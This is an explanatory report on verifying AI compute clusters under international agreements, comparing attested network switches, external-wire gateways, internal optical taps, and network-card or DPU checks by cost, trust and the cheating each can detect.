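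Governments may also pressure manufacturers. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya considers it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to withstand foreign governments, or even their own. If China wanted to verify an American cluster, for example, an American company's signature would be weak evidence.

### When the switches come from another company

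Many clusters mix suppliers. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists a system of H100 servers that use NVIDIA's NVLink switches and ConnectX network cards but are connected through an Arista Ethernet switch. A stolen NVIDIA key would let the operator fake attestations from NVIDIA chips and network cards, but not from Arista switches.

Suppose the operator has connected 15,000 chips to those switches, one per port, but declared only 10,000. With NVIDIA's key, the operator could disguise the other 5,000 as almost anything. The Arista switches would still report 15,000 ports in use, so the verifier would know that 5,000 of them needed an explanation.

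A flaw in the Arista switches would be harder to compensate for. If a compromised switch listed an undeclared server's port as empty, the verifier would have no other report showing the connection. A second supplier therefore helps only with links that both suppliers' devices report. This excludes the links inside each server, where NVIDIA makes the chips, the switches and the cards.

Switches from different makers can still share components, such as the same TPM or software library. Cankaya warns that cross-checks fail if the devices have the same vulnerabilities, and recommends independently sourced parts with little common code or architecture. Anyone can search open-source roots of trust such as Caliptra and OpenTitan for flaws, but a flaw that everyone misses would affect every product built on them.

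### Guarding a few switches or many chips

All this equipment is in the operator's building, whoever made it. Like CNAS and Shavit, Cankaya doubts that hardware alone can withstand a highly capable attacker, and so assumes that cameras, sensors or guards protect any verification equipment. How much protection the switches and chips need depends on how far the operator would go to tamper with them.

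In a minimally adversarial setting, ordinary signed reports may be enough. A cloud company that wouldn't open a server to falsify a report probably wouldn't open a switch either. Switches are then easier to attest, since the verifier has to check only about 210 of them instead of 10,000 chips.

In a covertly adversarial setting, the operator will tamper with devices if it expects to get away with it. Cankaya borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, under which cheating doesn't pay if

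q × L > G

Here q is the probability of detection, L is what the operator loses if caught, and G is what it gains by cheating.

Suppose inspectors open ten of the 210 switches at random and always recognise tampering. If the operator has altered 70 leaf switches to hide 5,000 chips, the inspectors have a 98% chance of finding at least one. If it has altered only two, enough to hide 144 chips, their chance is 9%. L would then have to be about 11 times G to deter the operator. Opening ten of 10,000 chips instead is slightly better, with a 14% chance of catching an operator who has tampered with 144 of them.

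The small number of switches makes them easier to protect permanently. A verifier could put 210 switches in locked cages and film them, whereas technicians regularly have to open the 1,250 servers that hold 10,000 chips. However, leaf switches often share racks with those servers, so the operator might have to rearrange the hall to cage the switches. The cages also can't stop anyone from running a cable between two servers.

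Cankaya also points out that covert operators can practise an attack on their own copies of the equipment until it works reliably, and that they can blame a failed check on a malfunction. A mismatched hash doesn't show whether someone cheated or a part broke, so the two sides need to agree beforehand how to investigate such failures.

An openly adversarial operator can expel the inspectors and replace the attested switches with ordinary ones, and the chips will work just as well. If the chips themselves need outside approval to exchange encrypted data, the restriction is harder to bypass, because the operator has to defeat protection in the chips. That advantage lasts only until someone finds an attack that is easy to repeat on every chip of the same design.

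### Equipment that neither side has to trust

Cankaya argues that researchers should stop trying to build processors that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have shown that an attacker can sabotage a chip during manufacturing by changing its dopants, the traces of other elements that control how its transistors behave. The sabotage adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, but Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

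His alternative is for each side to use its own processors and watch the other's. The parts both sides have to trust can be much simpler. An optical splitter, for example, can be two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light passes from one to the other. It contains no electronics, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al., 2026) applies this idea to every wire between a cluster and the outside world. Each wire passes through a gateway that processes outgoing data as follows.

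1. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header in which the operator could hide a message, such as port numbers and starting sequence numbers. The new values have to be random, so the operator's device and the verifier's device each commit to a number before either reveals it. The gateway combines the two numbers, which means that neither side can choose the result.
2. It stores the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the operator can't use the gaps between them as a code.
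3. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents of each group of packets, but not the headers.
4. The hashes travel to the verifier over a separate fibre. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything on that fibre, and the operator recomputes the hashes to check that the verifier's processor isn't leaking secrets.
5. The operator stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires.

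The verifier receives only hashes, which reveal almost nothing by themselves but commit the operator to one version of the data.

### What the verifier checks later

The verifier can choose any hash and require the operator to submit the data behind it to a secure facility. If the data is missing or produces a different hash, the operator fails the test. Otherwise, the facility reruns the declared model on the recorded inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs.

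The verifier only needs to test a random sample of records, just as it only needs to inspect a random sample of chips. For example, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who has misreported 0.1% of its records, no matter how much data the cluster handles.

The facility has to handle the operator's secrets without leaking them, a problem the gateway paper leaves to other work. In his MIRI paper, Cankaya proposes putting three small computer clusters inside the operator's data centre, cut off from other networks. The operator, the verifier and a third party each trust a different cluster. The clusters release a result only if all three agree, so this arrangement also depends on them not sharing a flaw.

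Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which perhaps neither side trusts. Cankaya would therefore have a simple, trusted device send the inputs to an ordinary AI chip but withhold the operator's claimed output. The device would then compare the two outputs. A sabotaged chip couldn't just return the claimed output, because it would never have received it.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar system, in which the verifier's device records commitments to encrypted traffic. It gives three options for the later check. The operator could repeat the computation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could do so inside one that the operator controls. The operator could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the computation was correct without revealing its data.

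### What the taps leave unproved

Taps on the outside wires make it harder for an operator to get undeclared results out of the building, but they don't show what the chips computed. The operator could still train a secret model and leave it on the cluster's disks, or send out a result small enough to hide in permitted traffic.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* identifies the text that AI models write as by far the largest remaining hiding place. A rerun doesn't always reproduce a model's output exactly, because small rounding differences can change which word comes next. The check has to tolerate some differences, and the operator can use that freedom to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 GPUs that each write 2,000 tokens per second, this comes to

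200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 45 hours to smuggle out. This worst case assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every output. Software that makes reruns exact could close most of the gap, and the paper cites DeepSeek's recent work as evidence that such software can run at scale with little loss of speed.

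An operator could also hide information in the timing of fake hardware failures, but the paper estimates that this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. The design doesn't limit messages hidden in users' incoming requests, however, so an operator could easily send secret instructions to the cluster.

All of this depends on the gateway being the only way in or out. A single unreported fibre would let the operator bypass it, so the verifier needs physical monitoring of the whole site, which the paper doesn't cover. The design also isn't meant to find undeclared chips. No one has built the complete gateway yet. The software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. However, engineers have built similar packet-scrubbing equipment that reaches that speed.

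### The cost of taps inside the data centre

Taps on internal links could show more of what the chips are doing, because gradients and other intermediate results pass over those links. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that optical taps on internal traffic would add 0.2% to 1.5% to the cost of a data centre. Taps on the outside wires would add less than 0.01%, because a cluster exchanges far less data with its users than its chips exchange with each other.

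The lowest figure, 0.2%, is for links between units of 256 H100s. Cankaya puts the cost of each unit at about $12 million, based on an estimate of $9.3 billion for the 200,000 GPUs in xAI's Colossus 1. Each unit would need the following equipment.

- Splitters on all 256 fibres leading to other units, at a trivial cost.
- An optical switch that selects one fibre at a time at random, at $10,000 to $15,000.
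- A reconfigurable chip (FPGA) to process the sampled data, at $5,000.

Other parts bring the total to about $25,000. This equipment would record only about 0.01% of the traffic. Cankaya considers that sufficient because the operator can't predict which data the taps will record and a single gradient is distinctive enough to check against the declared training run.

Taps closer to the chips cost more. Many short links use a type of fibre that loses too much light when split, and replacing the transceivers on these links could add about 1% to the cost of the data centre. Tapping storage traffic could reveal the loading of an undeclared model, and would add another 0.3% to 0.5%.

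These figures cover parts only and exclude the guards, cameras and inspections needed to keep the operator from bypassing the taps. They also assume that links still work after losing some of their light. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres showing that some links already receive a weak signal, and expects a further loss of about a tenth of the light to cause noticeably more failures.

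Supply could be a bigger obstacle than price. If the world's AI chips are equivalent to 15 million H100s, as Cankaya assumes, one optical switch for every 256 chips would mean about 58,600 switches. Manufacturers made only about 10,000 in 2023. He therefore suggests starting with the outside wires, adding storage within about a year, and extending the taps to traffic between chips over several years.

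Splitters don't work on copper cables, which carry all the NVLink traffic in a 72-GPU rack. Tapping those cables would require help from the company that makes the switch chips or the signal boosters, so the verifier would again depend on a supplier. The gap is even larger for Google's TPU pods, which can contain more than 9,000 chips. Cankaya notes that an entire frontier training run could happen inside one pod without sending any traffic through a tap between pods.

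Taps can also conflict with security features in the chips. With ordinary encryption, the operator can keep the keys and decrypt the recorded data later. Confidential computing hides the keys even from the operator, so the taps could record data that nobody can read. Cankaya says most frontier clusters don't encrypt their internal traffic yet, but NVIDIA's newer products make encryption easier.

### Checks built into the network card

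A verifier could also put the check where data leaves each server. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls a modified network card a promising way to place a guarantee processor on the AI chip's data path. The verifier then wouldn't have to trust the AI chip's inner workings, but it would have to trust the guarantee processor and the enclosure that protects it. A cluster of 10,000 chips with one card per chip would need 10,000 of these processors.

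Amodo, an engineering company that also works on network taps, has tried a simpler approach with existing hardware. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, its 2026 prototype limits the bandwidth of each server tray using data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors. Such a limit could block large-scale training but allow inference.

A DPU can enforce a limit outside the server's main processor, so it is harder to interfere with than Sarbakysh and Moskvin's software monitor. But the operator still owns the DPU, and someone has to vouch for its firmware. That may well be NVIDIA, because its full-stack AI products brought DPUs into ordinary companies, according to Patrick Kennedy of the hardware site ServeTheHome.

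| Mechanism | New equipment | Suitable for existing clusters | What it must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested switches | New switch software, and a signing key if the switch has none | Yes, if the switches have a TPM | Every switch, with another way to find cables that bypass them |
| Taps on outside wires | Gateways | Yes | Every wire leaving the site |
| Optical taps on internal traffic | Splitters, optical switches and sometimes transceivers | Yes for suitable fibre, not for copper | Every fibre at the chosen level |
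| Guarantee processor in the AI chip | New AI chips | No | Every data path of every chip |
| Guarantee processor in the network card | New network cards | Possibly | Every card, with another check for NVLink |
| Bandwidth limits on DPUs | A DPU for each tray | Yes | Every network connection out of the tray |

### Where each approach works best

Attested switches work best with an operator that cooperates, such as a cloud company that has to report to its own country's regulator. The switches are already there, and their port lists contain no customer data. The company doesn't have to weaken its optical links, keep copies of all its traffic or let foreign equipment into the building. The regulator can fine the company for false reports and may have legal power over the manufacturer too, so relying on one supplier's keys is less of a problem. If the regulator only needs a rough check, it could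 start with a simpler software traffic monitor, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate engineers could deploy in a couple of person-weeks.

Equipment that belongs to the verifier is better suited to rival states, because neither side has to trust the other's manufacturers. But they do have to trust the people who watch the building. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre, the devices they touch, the cables to the taps, and the outer perimeter. A state that considers its data centres military secrets might find this monitoring much harder to accept than a signed list of ports.

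The main advantage of on-chip mechanisms is that they move with the chips. If an operator takes 5,000 chips from a declared data centre to a secret one, the switches and taps stay behind. The switches would show that 5,000 ports had become empty, but not where the chips had gone. Chips that need outside approval to form a cluster would still need it in the new building. An agreement that starts before such chips are common would have to rely on switches, taps and inspections for the chips already in use.
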